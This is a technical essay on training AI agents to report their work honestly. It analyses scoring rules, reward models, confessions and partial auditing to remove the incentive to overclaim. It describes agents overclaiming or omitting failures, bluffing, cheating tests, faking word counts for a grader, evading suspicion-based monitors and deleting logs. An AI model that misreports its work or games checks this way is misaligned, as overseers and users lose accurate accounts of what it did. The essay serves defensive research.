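Raters who use the evidence can produce correct labels, but the developer still has to turn those labels into the scores that train the agent. The developer can lose much of the benefit of checking if the scoring rule leaves out the report or if the reward model scores new runs without access to the evidence.

### Three scoring rules

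The simplest way to use the rating form from the previous section is to train on the score for the work and drop the score for the report. Run B's false message then adds nothing to the score for its seven modules, so training no longer rewards overclaiming. But it doesn't reward candour either, because a failed run gets the same score whether the agent admits the failure or hides it.

The table compares this rule with two others. Each migrated module is worth one point. The second rule subtracts three points if the report contains a false claim. The third gives the report its own score, which is +1 if it correctly describes the main gap in the work, 0 if it leaves the gap out, and −3 if it makes a false claim about it. In the complete run, the gap is that the agent never ran the slow tests.

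| Work | Report | Example | Outcome only | Outcome minus penalty | Separate scores (work / report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Accurate | "All ten done, slow tests not run" | 10 | 10 | 10 / +1 |
| Complete | Overclaiming | "All ten done, slow tests pass" | 10 | 7 | 10 / −3 |
| Complete | Omitting | "All ten done" | 10 | 10 | 10 / 0 |
| Partial | Accurate | "Eight done, two outstanding" | 8 | 8 | 8 / +1 |
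| Partial | Overclaiming | "All ten done" | 8 | 5 | 8 / −3 |
| Partial | Omitting | "The new library calls are in place" | 8 | 8 | 8 / 0 |
| Failed | Accurate | "None done, the library would not install" | 0 | 0 | 0 / +1 |
| Failed | Overclaiming | "All ten done" | 0 | −3 | 0 / −3 |
| Failed | Omitting | "I worked through the ten modules" | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several runs of the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose each of the four runs in a group migrates eight modules. Two reports are accurate, one overclaims and one omits the gap. Under the outcome-only rule, all four runs score 8, so none is above average and training doesn't reinforce the accurate reports over the others. If the agent learned elsewhere to overclaim, it will probably keep doing so.

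With the penalty, the average falls to 7.25. The overclaiming run is now 2.25 below average, but the run with the omission is 0.75 above it, like the two accurate ones. Training therefore reinforces omission as strongly as accurate reporting. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission.

The penalty could also make a less candid model look better. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review far more often than Grok-4.6, which usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete, so the second rule would penalise Opus more. But Opus admitted that its review was incomplete in 41% of such runs, compared with 24% for Grok.

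The third rule does distinguish an accurate report from an omission. In the group of four, the average report score is −0.25, so the omission at first scores slightly above average. Once the agent stops overclaiming and the other three reports are accurate, the omission falls 0.75 below average and training starts to discourage it.

Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring rule before using it by holding the work records fixed and comparing three reports on them: an overstated one, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. All three should get the same credit for the work but different scores for the report. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, including a chart button where it had only added the supporting import. A faithful correction keeps the places that did get the tooltip and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also avoid the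 error, but it would hide real progress. As Yang and colleagues say, it is still untested whether training on such scores makes agents more faithful without reducing their progress.

### Penalties that teach an agent to say nothing

An agent often can't be sure that a claim is true. If it believes a claim with probability $p$, stating it under the third rule earns $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, and leaving it out earns 0. Stating it therefore pays only if the agent is more than 75% sure. For a penalty of $\lambda$, the threshold is

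$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this kind of reward on school maths problems. A small model earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Before this training it was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering should stop paying once the penalty exceeds $0.70/0.30$, or about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training. At about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems, although it could have solved many more. (Both penalties are conversions from the payoff ratios in the paper.)

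Unlike the maths model, an agent that is only 70% sure that all the tests pass can run them. A fairly high penalty can encourage it to do so, as long as it has enough time and context left. Otherwise the penalty is likely to lead the agent to write sentences such as "the migration should be largely in place", which no evidence can contradict.

The developer can keep such sentences from earning any reward by deciding in advance which questions every report must answer. For the migration, these could be "Which modules still use the old library?" and "Which tests did you not run?" An agent that writes "some modules may need further work" hasn't answered the first question and scores 0. Fixed questions also stop an agent from collecting points by listing many trivial faults. An invented gap is a false answer, so it should carry the same penalty as an overclaim.

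### Paying too much for admitting failure

A second experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov shows how a reward for bad news can go wrong. They trained two small code models to judge whether Python functions were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and earned $r$ if a program confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" earned $b$ without any check, even if the function was buggy. The researchers call a wrong "correct" answer a bluff.

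If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, the honest answer on a buggy function earns $pr$ on average and the bluff always earns $b$. Bluffing should therefore become the dominant behavior when $pr/b$ is below 1. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did, although some just below 1 recovered because training made the models better at finding working inputs.

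Raising the ratio from 2 to 3 made the two code models worse at recognizing correct functions. At a ratio of 2, they called 79% and 78% of the correct functions correct, about the same as before training (80% and 74%). At a ratio of 3, they caught 93% and 87% of the buggy functions but called only 45% and 52% of the correct ones correct. They lost reward on the correct functions they called buggy, because those answers earned nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to spillover, where an update that makes "buggy" more likely on one function also makes it more likely on others.

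These were single runs of small models that gave one-word verdicts, so the ratio of 3 won't transfer to agent reports, but the spillover might. An agent that gets a large bonus for admitting gaps could start reporting gaps that don't exist. The third rule limits this risk by giving the same +1 for accurate good news and accurate bad news. The bluffing result also suggests that a claim marked "not settled" should get no reward, because a guaranteed reward would favor it over claims that have to pass a check.

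### A reward model that sees only the report

A reward model that takes only the user's request and the agent's final message as input can reward overclaiming even if all its training labels were correct.

Suppose the developer verifies the value $V$ of each run and trains the reward model to predict it from the message $m$, minimising the average squared error. The model has to give the same score to every run with the same message. The single number with the smallest squared error is the average, so

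$$r(m) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid m]$$

Let $q$ be the share of "all done" reports that are true, and suppose the false ones come from runs with seven modules. Then

$$r(\text{all done}) = 10q + 7(1-q) = 7 + 3q$$

If 80% of these reports are true, the score is 9.4, while the candid report of eight modules scores 8. A trusting rater arrived at the same two scores earlier, but here no rater believed a false report. The labels contained the information, but the reward model could not use it. The candid report scores higher only if $7 + 3q < 8$, meaning that fewer than a third of the "all done" reports are true.

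The derivation assumes that the verified values are exact, that candid reports are always true, that true and false "all done" reports are worded alike, and that the reward model learns from values. The numbers change somewhat if it learns instead from choices between an "all done" run and a candid run with eight modules. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters with evidence prefer the "all done" run 88% of the time when its report is true and 27% when it is false. If 80% of "all done" reports are true, the "all done" run wins 76% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 instead of 1.4. The candid run scores higher when fewer than 38% of "all done" reports are true, or fewer than 50% if raters always pick the better run.

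The source of the false reports matters more. If they came from runs with eight modules instead of seven, the score for "all done" would be an average of tens and eights, so it could never fall below 8. The candid report would then never score higher, however many of the other reports were false.

Adding a penalty for false claims to the labels doesn't solve this, because the reward model can't distinguish false reports from true ones and spreads the penalty over all of them. With a three-point penalty, "all done" still scores 8.8. The penalty would have to exceed seven points to bring that score below 8, and then an agent that had migrated all ten modules would also score less than one that had migrated eight.

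The 80% may well be too high. In OverclaimBench, agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409. Even if all 366 complete runs had claimed a full review, only 47% of such claims would have been true. The figure is at most 69% for Grok-4.6, and all 22 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's claims were false. At 47%, "all done" would still score 8.4 in the migration example, which is higher than the candid report's score.

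A reward model might pick up clues in the wording of real messages, which vary more than "all done", but the agent can learn to avoid those clues. Some misleading reports also contain nothing false. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), agents match fictional orders to delivery records, and one way to cheat is to remove an unresolved order from the job. The cheating agent's report is then literally true, while an agent that made honest mistakes overstates its accuracy, so a monitor that reads only the reports could easily suspect the wrong agent.

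The share of true reports also changes as the agent learns which message pays. A reward model that the developer fitted once goes on using the old share:

| Share of "all done" reports that are true | Score from the original reward model | Score after refitting on new labels | Candid report of eight modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 33% | 9.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 7.3 | 8 |

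Collecting new labels as the agent changes limits overclaiming, but poorly. The incentive to overclaim remains until two of every three "all done" reports are false. By then, finished runs have also lost their advantage, as they did with a distrustful rater.

A better approach is to put the evidence in the reward model's input. A reward model that sees the diff and the test results can score the three runs at 10, 8 and 7 regardless of the agent's messages. The developer then has to collect evidence for the training runs as well as the runs that raters label. The developer also still needs new labels from time to time, because the agent may find faults that the evidence doesn't reveal. The old problem remains for runs that nobody checks, and their number depends on how much checking the developer can do.

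### Asking the agent for proof

Checking whole runs takes a lot of work, so some researchers have agents point to the evidence themselves. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this with agents that operate Android phones. When an agent finishes, it submits a message and a list of numbers. Each number identifies one of the agent's actions and the phone's response to it. The software copies those pairs from the log, so the agent can't edit them or replace them with a description.

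The agent may also take extra steps just to produce proof. For example, after installing a browser extension, it can open the toolbar to show the new icon. This addresses a problem Wang and colleagues found in phone agents, where judges rejected successful runs because no screenshot showed the result.

The model DeepSeek-R1 then checks the submission in two stages. It first decides whether the evidence is relevant to the task. Clear proof of failure, such as a screen showing that the Wi-Fi is still on, counts as valid. The second stage happens only if the agent claims success, and in it the verifier must assume that anything not shown didn't happen. The verifier judges each submission three times, and at least two verdicts must be positive. Relevant evidence adds 0.2 to the reward, and confirmed success adds another 0.8. A formatting error subtracts 1, and a further penalty discourages long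 submissions.

On AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 10.1% with prompting alone to 26.8% after learning from example runs and 36.2% after reinforcement learning. By the end of training, agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task. It isn't clear how much submitting evidence contributed to the gains, because the comparison doesn't include an agent trained with reinforcement learning that didn't submit evidence. The main results also measure how many tasks agents completed, not how often they made false claims.

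The reward doesn't favour honest failure over false success. An agent that fails, admits it and submits relevant evidence earns 0.2. It earns the same if it submits that evidence but claims success and the verifier rejects the claim. If the verifier wrongly accepts one such claim in ten, falsely claiming success earns 0.28 on average. Subtracting a little more than 0.09 for each rejected claim would make admitting failure the better choice, but it would also penalise agents that succeed but submit weak proof.

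SmartSnap lets the agent select the evidence, though not write it, which conflicts with the rule that an agent should do neither. An agent could submit the screen where it turned the Wi-Fi off and leave out the later one where it accidentally turned it back on. Assuming the worst about missing evidence doesn't help, because the verifier has no sign that anything is missing. It would be safer to use the agent's selection as a guide to the log and add a final-state check that the developer chooses. The verifier would still read much less than the full run.

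### Confessions

Another approach extends the separate report score by asking the agent for a second report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a "confession" when prompted by a system message after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses with reasons whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

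A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Unlike someone who calls a real tip line, the model is rewarded for reporting its own misconduct and keeps any reward the misconduct earned.

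In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the counts right, apparently to convince a grader. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 22% of them, it would have failed to confess one violation in five. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to real confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

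OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, whose scores rose under the weak grader and fell under a stronger one. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a consistent false one.

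That explanation is more convincing for admissions than for denials. A grader can quickly confirm a fault that the model points out, but confirming that nothing went wrong means checking all the work. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 5% of true confessions as inaccurate but notices only 1% of hidden faults. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model gets more reward on average by hiding faults. Outcome evidence can change this by helping the grader notice more of them. OpenAI designed confessions to work without knowing for certain whether the model followed the instructions, but a developer can still give the grader a diff and test results where they exist.

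Confessions also don't change the main answer. The agent in Run B could tell the user that all ten modules are done, receive the full reward for that message, and then admit in the confession that three are unfinished. The user benefits only if they see the confession or someone acts on it. OpenAI acknowledges this and describes confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour, not prevent it. The experiment was a small proof of concept.

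Using the confession to correct the main reward would remove the reason to confess. If an honest confession earns 1 point but leads the developer to lower Run B's main reward from 9.4 to 7, the model loses 1.4 points overall by confessing. The developer should therefore base penalties for false claims in the main answer on the outcome evidence.

A developer could apply the same separation to the agent's ordinary report, training its actions on the work score and its final message on the report score. A high score on one would then not make up for a low score on the other. Any gain in accuracy would also be in the report that the user reads.

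### Whether rewarding truth also rewards honesty

Outcome evidence can show whether a claim is true, but not whether the agent believed it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. The paper works out when rewarding truthful answers also encourages honest ones.

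If a true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0, an agent's expected reward for an answer equals the probability it assigns to that answer being true. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most probable, which is the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee is later rewarded for each decision that a perfect video review shows to be correct, the referee's best policy is to follow the linesmen and so always report honestly, even though some decisions will be wrong.

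They also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if the agent is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth. A second referee has perfect linesmen but isn't capable enough. He wrongly believes that they took bribes, so he ignores their reports and makes honest mistakes. The proof covers almost all environments of a certain type, in which the answer doesn't affect the facts it describes. It also assumes that the agent and developer share concepts.

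The evaluator's errors have to be unpredictable too. Suppose a flaky test makes the checker give the wrong verdict at random in 10% of cases. An answer that the agent believes with probability $p$ then gets an average reward of $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, so the agent still gets the most reward by giving the answer it thinks most probable. But if the tests never cover one feature and the agent can learn this, it gets more reward by always reporting that the feature works. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent ends up giving the answers that the evaluator believes. The faulty benchmark tests that OpenAI found are the kind of mistake an agent might learn.

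The argument assumes that the agent must answer a question, so it doesn't cover omissions, which is another reason to fix the questions in advance. It also counts a best guess as honest even if the agent is only 51% sure, while a user would want to know about the doubt. Friedl and colleagues mention scoring rules that reward stated probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, can give an agent $1 - (x - y)^2$, where $x$ is the probability it states and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. An agent that is 60% sure that the tests pass has an expected score of 0.76 if it states 60% and 0.60 if it states 100%.

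Even perfect labels can't guarantee honesty beyond the tasks that the developer checked. An agent that reports what is true and an agent that reports what the evaluator would conclude give the same answers whenever the evaluator is right, so training on those answers alone can't separate them. Their answers differ when the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that training with no preference between equally capable agents may produce either kind. They don't say how likely it is to produce the second kind, and real training may well favour one, since models already have habits from earlier training.

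Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model's internal activity can still track the truth after the model has stopped reporting it. They trained models on logic puzzles with a reward for giving a particular answer, without checking whether it was right, and ten of the models ended up giving that answer almost every time. Before this training, they had fitted a simple classifier to the starting model's internal activity to distinguish puzzles where the answer was right from those where it was wrong. On the ten trained models, the classifier still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

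## Deciding how much to check

A reward model given the evidence can score a run correctly whatever the agent reports, but producing that evidence can take hours for a long run, so most developers will check only some runs. In the migration example, checking about a quarter of them can be enough to remove the incentive to overclaim, but sometimes even checking all of them isn't, depending on how training uses the results.

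### What a developer's judgement cost in 2024

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how long developers take to choose between two short programs. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers already knew the right answers from running tests for correctness, counting processor instructions for efficiency, and checking security with a static analyser, which looks for known weaknesses without running the code.

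| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per developer | 6.8 | 9 | 9 |
| Accuracy of the majority, with ties counted as half right | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Pairs without a clear choice | 19% | 11% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the majority picked a side | 93% | 78% | 87% |

The last row and most of the row above it follow from the ranges that Liu and colleagues report around their scores. They show that security scored so low because the developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. Each of those ties earned half a point, for 37 points in total. On the few remaining pairs, the developers were usually right. But most of these labels would teach a reward model nothing about security, because a tie doesn't favour the safer program. None of the developers reported low confidence in their security labels.

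If three developers each spend 6.8 minutes on a pair, labeling 10,000 pairs for correctness takes 3,400 hours. Liu and colleagues estimate an average cost of $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage. With engineers who charge $100 an hour, the 10,000 labels would cost $340,000.

The language models of the time cost far less, but the best of them picked the correct program only 68.9% of the time. Newer models may well have closed that gap. Removing comments from the code, which a short script can do, improved accuracy. When Liu and colleagues left the comments in, the accuracy of two models they had trained fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing.

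### What an agent run costs

Agent runs take longer to judge than short programs do. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, reviewed errors that a model judge had flagged. This took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per data-science run. The reviewers didn't look for errors that the judge had missed, so a full review would take longer. *Counsel* cites an estimate of about two hours to annotate a SWE-bench run.

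Ten thousand pairs contain 20,000 runs. Having one reviewer check each run would take about 8,300 hours at 25 minutes per run, or 40,000 hours at two hours per run.

Developers spend some of their checking time finding out things they don't need to know. A preference label usually needs only a run's outcome, which is easier to establish than the step that caused a failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for that step in long failed runs. When two of them read the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

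Environments and tests also take a lot of work, but the developer builds them only once per task. *AgentSynth* (2025) puts the labour behind OSWorld, which covers ordinary desktop software, at about 4.4 hours per task, and that behind TheAgentCompany, which simulates a workplace, at about 17.1 hours. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), annotators needed about four hours to design, carry out and record each task. If a developer trains on 1,000 runs of a task that took 17.1 hours to build, that is about one minute of labour per run. It therefore makes sense to apply automatic checks to every run and ration only human review and other expensive checks.

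Developers can also build tasks that are easy to check. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) combines small problems with known answers into "escape rooms" for teams of agents, so a program can label every step. This produced 5,200 labelled runs without human or model annotators. But an escape room isn't much like a library migration, so an agent that reports accurately on one may not do so on the other.

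Waiting for results can also be a problem. Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a crash that occurs at random about once a week. If the fix doesn't work, there is still a 37% chance of seeing no crash in the first week. The chance of seeing no crash falls to 5% only after three weeks, and by then training may have changed the agent's behaviour.

### When overclaiming stops paying

Suppose that training gives each run a numerical score. Let $g$ be what an agent gains by overclaiming instead of reporting honestly when nobody checks, and let $L$ be what it loses when somebody does. If the developer checks a random share $c$ of runs, the average gain from overclaiming is

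$$(1-c)\,g - c\,L$$

This is negative when

$$c > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

In the migration example, Run B looks worth 9.4 modules without a check and Run A looks worth 8, so $g$ is 1.4. A check lowers Run B to 7, one less than Run A, so $L$ is 1 and the developer has to check more than 58% of runs. If the developer also deducts three modules for a false report, $L$ is 4 and the threshold falls to 26%.

Without a penalty, checking may never make an honest report score higher than an inflated one. If an agent migrates eight modules and reports ten, a check only lowers its score to 8, the same score an honest report would have received. Here $L$ is 0 and the threshold is 100%. The three-module penalty lowers the threshold to 32%.

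The formula assumes that the agent can't tell which runs the developer will check, that checks are always right, and that training follows the average reward. If checks catch only four in five overclaims, perhaps because a test is flawed, the developer has to divide the threshold by 0.8, which raises it from 26% to about 32%.

Economists have worked on this problem since 1979, when Robert Townsend studied loans in which the lender had to pay to verify the borrower's return. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes some of the later work. Border and Sobel (1987) chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth. Estornell and colleagues (2021) studied limited audit budgets with fines for people who misreport to obtain resources.

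*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) derives an audit rule of the same form. Suppose an honest report gets a favourable decision half the time, a flattering false one gets it 90% of the time, and a liar who is caught gets nothing. The rule audits the flattering report with probability $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or 44%. The formula above gives the same answer, with $g = 0.4$ and $L = 0.5$. When such a rule works, everyone tells the truth and the auditor audits only honest people. A developer's checks may therefore still be necessary after they stop finding overclaims.

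Unlike a borrower, who can consider the risk of an audit in advance, a policy learns from the rewards it has received. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested partial checking with a language model that solved programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, and at the start it did so in about a quarter of its runs. An honest failure earned 0.5, a pass earned 3.5, and a cheating run caught by the real tests earned −2.5. Both $g$ and $L$ are therefore 3, and the formula gives a threshold of 50%. Li and colleagues checked a random third of the passing runs. By the last ten steps of training, cheating had risen to between 46% and 56% of runs, compared with 53% when nobody checked. This fits the formula, but only roughly, because the training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of runs.

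### Why pairwise labels need more checking

Pairwise labels behave differently if the reward model can't see which pairs somebody checked. In the migration example, raters prefer Run B in 80% of unchecked pairs and 27% of checked ones. The reward model sees the same two messages either way, so it learns the average. Run A wins more often than Run B only if

$$0.80\,(1-c) + 0.27\,c < 0.5$$

The developer therefore has to check about 57% of pairs, almost the same as with scores. A penalty of three modules cuts Run B's share of the checked pairs to about 2%, which lowers the threshold to about 39%. Larger penalties hardly help:

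| Penalty for a false report, in modules | Share to check, with scores | Share to check, with pairwise labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% |
| 1 | 41% | 44% |
| 3 | 26% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% |
| Unlimited | Close to 0% | 38% |

The limit exists because a pairwise label records only which run is worse, not how much worse. A rater records the same preference for Run A whether they find Run B's false report slightly annoying or disgraceful. Even if Run B loses every checked pair, it still wins 80% of the others, so the developer has to check at least 38% of pairs. Economists study similar cases, and *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) mentions work on audits with limited punishment.

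These figures assume that the developer randomly chooses which pairs to check, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that raters' trust in unchecked reports stays at 80%. They also assume that every "all done" report in these pairs is false, which helps the developer. If one in five is true and there is no penalty, the threshold rises from 57% to 74%. Above the 38% limit from the previous section, even checking every pair isn't enough.

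The developer can get around the limit by giving checked pairs more weight. If the developer checks 25% of pairs and counts each of them four times, the checked pairs make up 57% of the total weight, just enough for Run A to win. But any mistake in a checked label also counts four times.

Li and colleagues saw the effect of such noise in a second task, where a model had to reach a target number by arithmetic and could cheat by changing the target. They checked 28% of the passing runs and increased each penalty to make up for the cheating they missed. This almost eliminated cheating, but the trained models' success rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with smaller penalties and better-chosen checks. Including the evidence in the reward model's input avoids this problem, as does giving the report a separate numerical score.

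### When only one answer needs proof

Often the developer can check one answer but not its opposite, as with the "buggy" and "correct" verdicts that Bottman and Oblomkov studied. Their rule was that bluffing replaces honest answers during training when $pr/b$, the average reward for an honest answer divided by the guaranteed reward for a bluff, is below 1. They tested it mainly on logic puzzles, in which a model had to say whether a goal followed from a set of facts and rules. A "yes" earned $b$ even without a proof, while a "no" earned $r$ only if the model correctly listed everything that did follow. In six of the seven combinations of model and task, they found lower and upper bounds on the ratio at which honest answers began to survive training. Four of these ranges contained 1, as the rule predicts, and two lay slightly below it.

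Partial checking can move a reward across that threshold. If the developer checks a share $c$ of the unproved answers and gives no reward for those it finds false, the average reward for a bluff is $b(1-c)$. Honesty has the higher average reward when $c$ exceeds $1 - pr/b$, which is 20% when $pr/b$ is 0.8. This minimum share is again $g/(g+L)$, with $g = b - pr$ and $L = pr$. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this kind of partial checking.

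They tested whether the check itself matters or only the average reward. In a "lottery" version, the honest answer earned $r$ at random, regardless of whether its proof was valid, at the rate the starting model would have earned it with real checks. They compared nine pairs of runs with ratios below 1. Five of the runs with real checks stayed honest and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. With real checks, the models learned to produce valid proofs more often, so the average reward for honest answers rose during training. In four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, the share of valid proofs rose from 77% to about 86%, enough to lift the ratio above 1.

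Early results can be misleading, however. With ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty on the logic puzzles fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering to at least 94%. The code models' honesty fell almost to zero at a ratio of 1.25 and was still recovering when training ended. This happens because the model learns to say "correct" more often on correct functions, and at first it does the same on buggy ones. It is the reverse of the spillover that made models call correct functions buggy when honesty was rewarded too heavily.

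Bottman and Oblomkov recommend keeping the ratio above 1 with some margin, but not so high that the model starts reporting bugs that don't exist. Developers should measure $p$ on the model they are training, and can start with a generous reward for honesty and lower it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, three models trained this way ended up 78% to 82% honest at a ratio of 0.92 (measured with the original model's $p$), while models trained at that ratio from the start ended up 20% to 47% honest. All these models were small (at most 3.8 billion parameters), and many of the results come from single runs.

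For an agent report, $p$ would be the chance that a check confirms an honest admission. A judge that rejects many honest admissions lowers $p$ and makes bluffing more attractive.

### Which runs to check

The thresholds above assume random checks. A developer with a small budget can do better by choosing carefully which runs to check, but the policy may learn how the developer chooses.

| Rule | Which runs the developer checks | How the policy can anticipate it | Safeguard |
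|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A share drawn by lot | It can't, unless the checked tasks look different | Use the same environment whether or not a check follows |
| Risk-based | Runs that a model or classifier finds suspicious | Avoid whatever looks suspicious | Give every run some chance of a check |
| Claim-triggered | Runs whose reports claim success | Make vaguer claims | Require answers to fixed questions |

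Claim-triggered checking is a sensible default because an agent has little to gain from falsely admitting failure. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* suggests checking even less, by verifying a claim only if it decides the outcome. In the migration example, the developer would start with Run B's claim about the modules, because that claim makes Run B the likely winner. If the claim is true, the developer doesn't need to check Run A's lower number. If it is false, Run A becomes the likely winner, and the developer would check its claim next. An overclaim that would lose the comparison even if believed can go unchecked, because the agent gains nothing from it.

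Li and colleagues' most successful method was also claim-triggered, because they checked only runs that had passed the weak test. They started with the problems where the fewest of the model's 16 attempts had passed. Training reinforces a cheating run most on these problems, because its reward is furthest above the group's average. A cheating run that is the only pass among 16 attempts is reinforced almost seven times as strongly as one that is among twelve passes.

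With the same penalty and the same rule for setting the budget, this method almost eliminated cheating within about ten training steps, using about half as many checks as random selection. It worked when Li and colleagues checked a fifth of the passing runs but failed at a tenth, where raising the penalty suppressed cheating only temporarily. When the penalty only reduced a caught cheat's reward to that of an honest failure, choosing the problems with the fewest passes worked no better than choosing at random.

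The experiments used small models, two kinds of task and only 40 training steps, and the thorough check was reliable. With longer training, the policy might learn to cheat mainly on problems where most attempts pass. Li and colleagues saw cheating spread to such problems in runs where the penalty was too weak to stop it quickly.

Risk-based checking is easier to evade. If agents learned to avoid the phrases that Advani's classifier picks up, the developer would see fewer suspicious runs and might conclude that overclaiming had fallen.

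*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if an imperfect check is the only source of feedback, the training record looks the same whether or not the runs the check accepts are correct. No analysis of that record can show that errors exist, so the developer needs some independent checks.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends giving every run a known chance of human review, and that chance must never be zero. Suppose a developer has 1,000 runs and a classifier flags 100 of them. People review half of the flagged runs and 5% of the others:

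| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Overclaims found | Each one counts as | Estimated overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The estimate is 100 overclaims, or 10% of all runs. Without the 45 reviews of ordinary runs, the developer would have missed 40 of those overclaims. The estimate for ordinary runs is rough because it rests on only two cases, but the method's estimates are right on average even if the classifier is poor.

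### Runs that nobody can check

Check coverage, the share of runs that outcome evidence can settle, limits how much a developer can check, whatever its budget. Coverage of 30% is enough for a threshold of 26% only if the agent can't tell which runs are covered. An agent can usually tell whether it is writing a strategy paper or code that has a test suite, so it could learn to report accurately on the code and still overclaim about the paper.

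If nobody can check any run of a task, the developer should not train the report score on those runs. Raters can still give preferences about style or judgement.

Scoring is harder when the developer can check some runs of a task but not others. If uncheckable runs get full credit, training can reward the policy for leaving no evidence, for example by deleting its logs or putting the work on a server that the developer can't query. If they count as failures, the policy can lose reward for problems it didn't cause. The developer should find out why the evidence is missing. If the harness crashed, the developer should drop the run. If the agent could reasonably have left evidence and didn't, the developer should count that against the run. In other cases, the developer should label the claim "not settled" and give it no credit.

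When a result will arrive later, the developer can leave the label open until it does. A late label can still help train a reward model that is given the evidence, even if the policy has since changed.

Developers shouldn't treat a model's guess about an unchecked run as a verified outcome. If humans review a random sample of runs, developers can measure how often the guesses are wrong and correct for the errors. They can't do this for runs that nobody can ever check, because there are no reviews to compare the guesses with.

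## Testing whether overclaiming still pays

The thresholds in the previous section depend on assumed numbers, such as a rater who believes 80% of "all done" reports. Developers can replace these assumptions with measurements of the raters' labels, the reward model's scores, and the trained policy's behaviour. Testing in that order makes sense because labels that reward overclaiming will probably lead the policy to overclaim, and fixing labels before training takes much less effort than retraining.

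### Swapping the report

The first test builds on the rater-checking cases described earlier. The developer takes a finished run and replaces its accurate report with one that overclaims, leaving the run and its evidence unchanged. If raters label the two versions differently, the difference is due to the report.

A rater who sees the same diff twice with different reports will guess what the test is about. It is better to compare each version with the same rival run and to show the two versions to different raters. In the migration example, suppose the rival also migrated eight modules and accurately reported eight. Run A's work then wins or loses against it as follows:

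| What raters go by | Wins with Run A's own report | Wins with Run B's report | Gain from overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Evidence, scoring only the work | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Evidence, with a three-module penalty for false reports | 50% | 5% | −45 points |

The labels no longer reward overclaiming if the gain in the last column is zero or negative. The gain must be negative to remove an existing habit of overclaiming.

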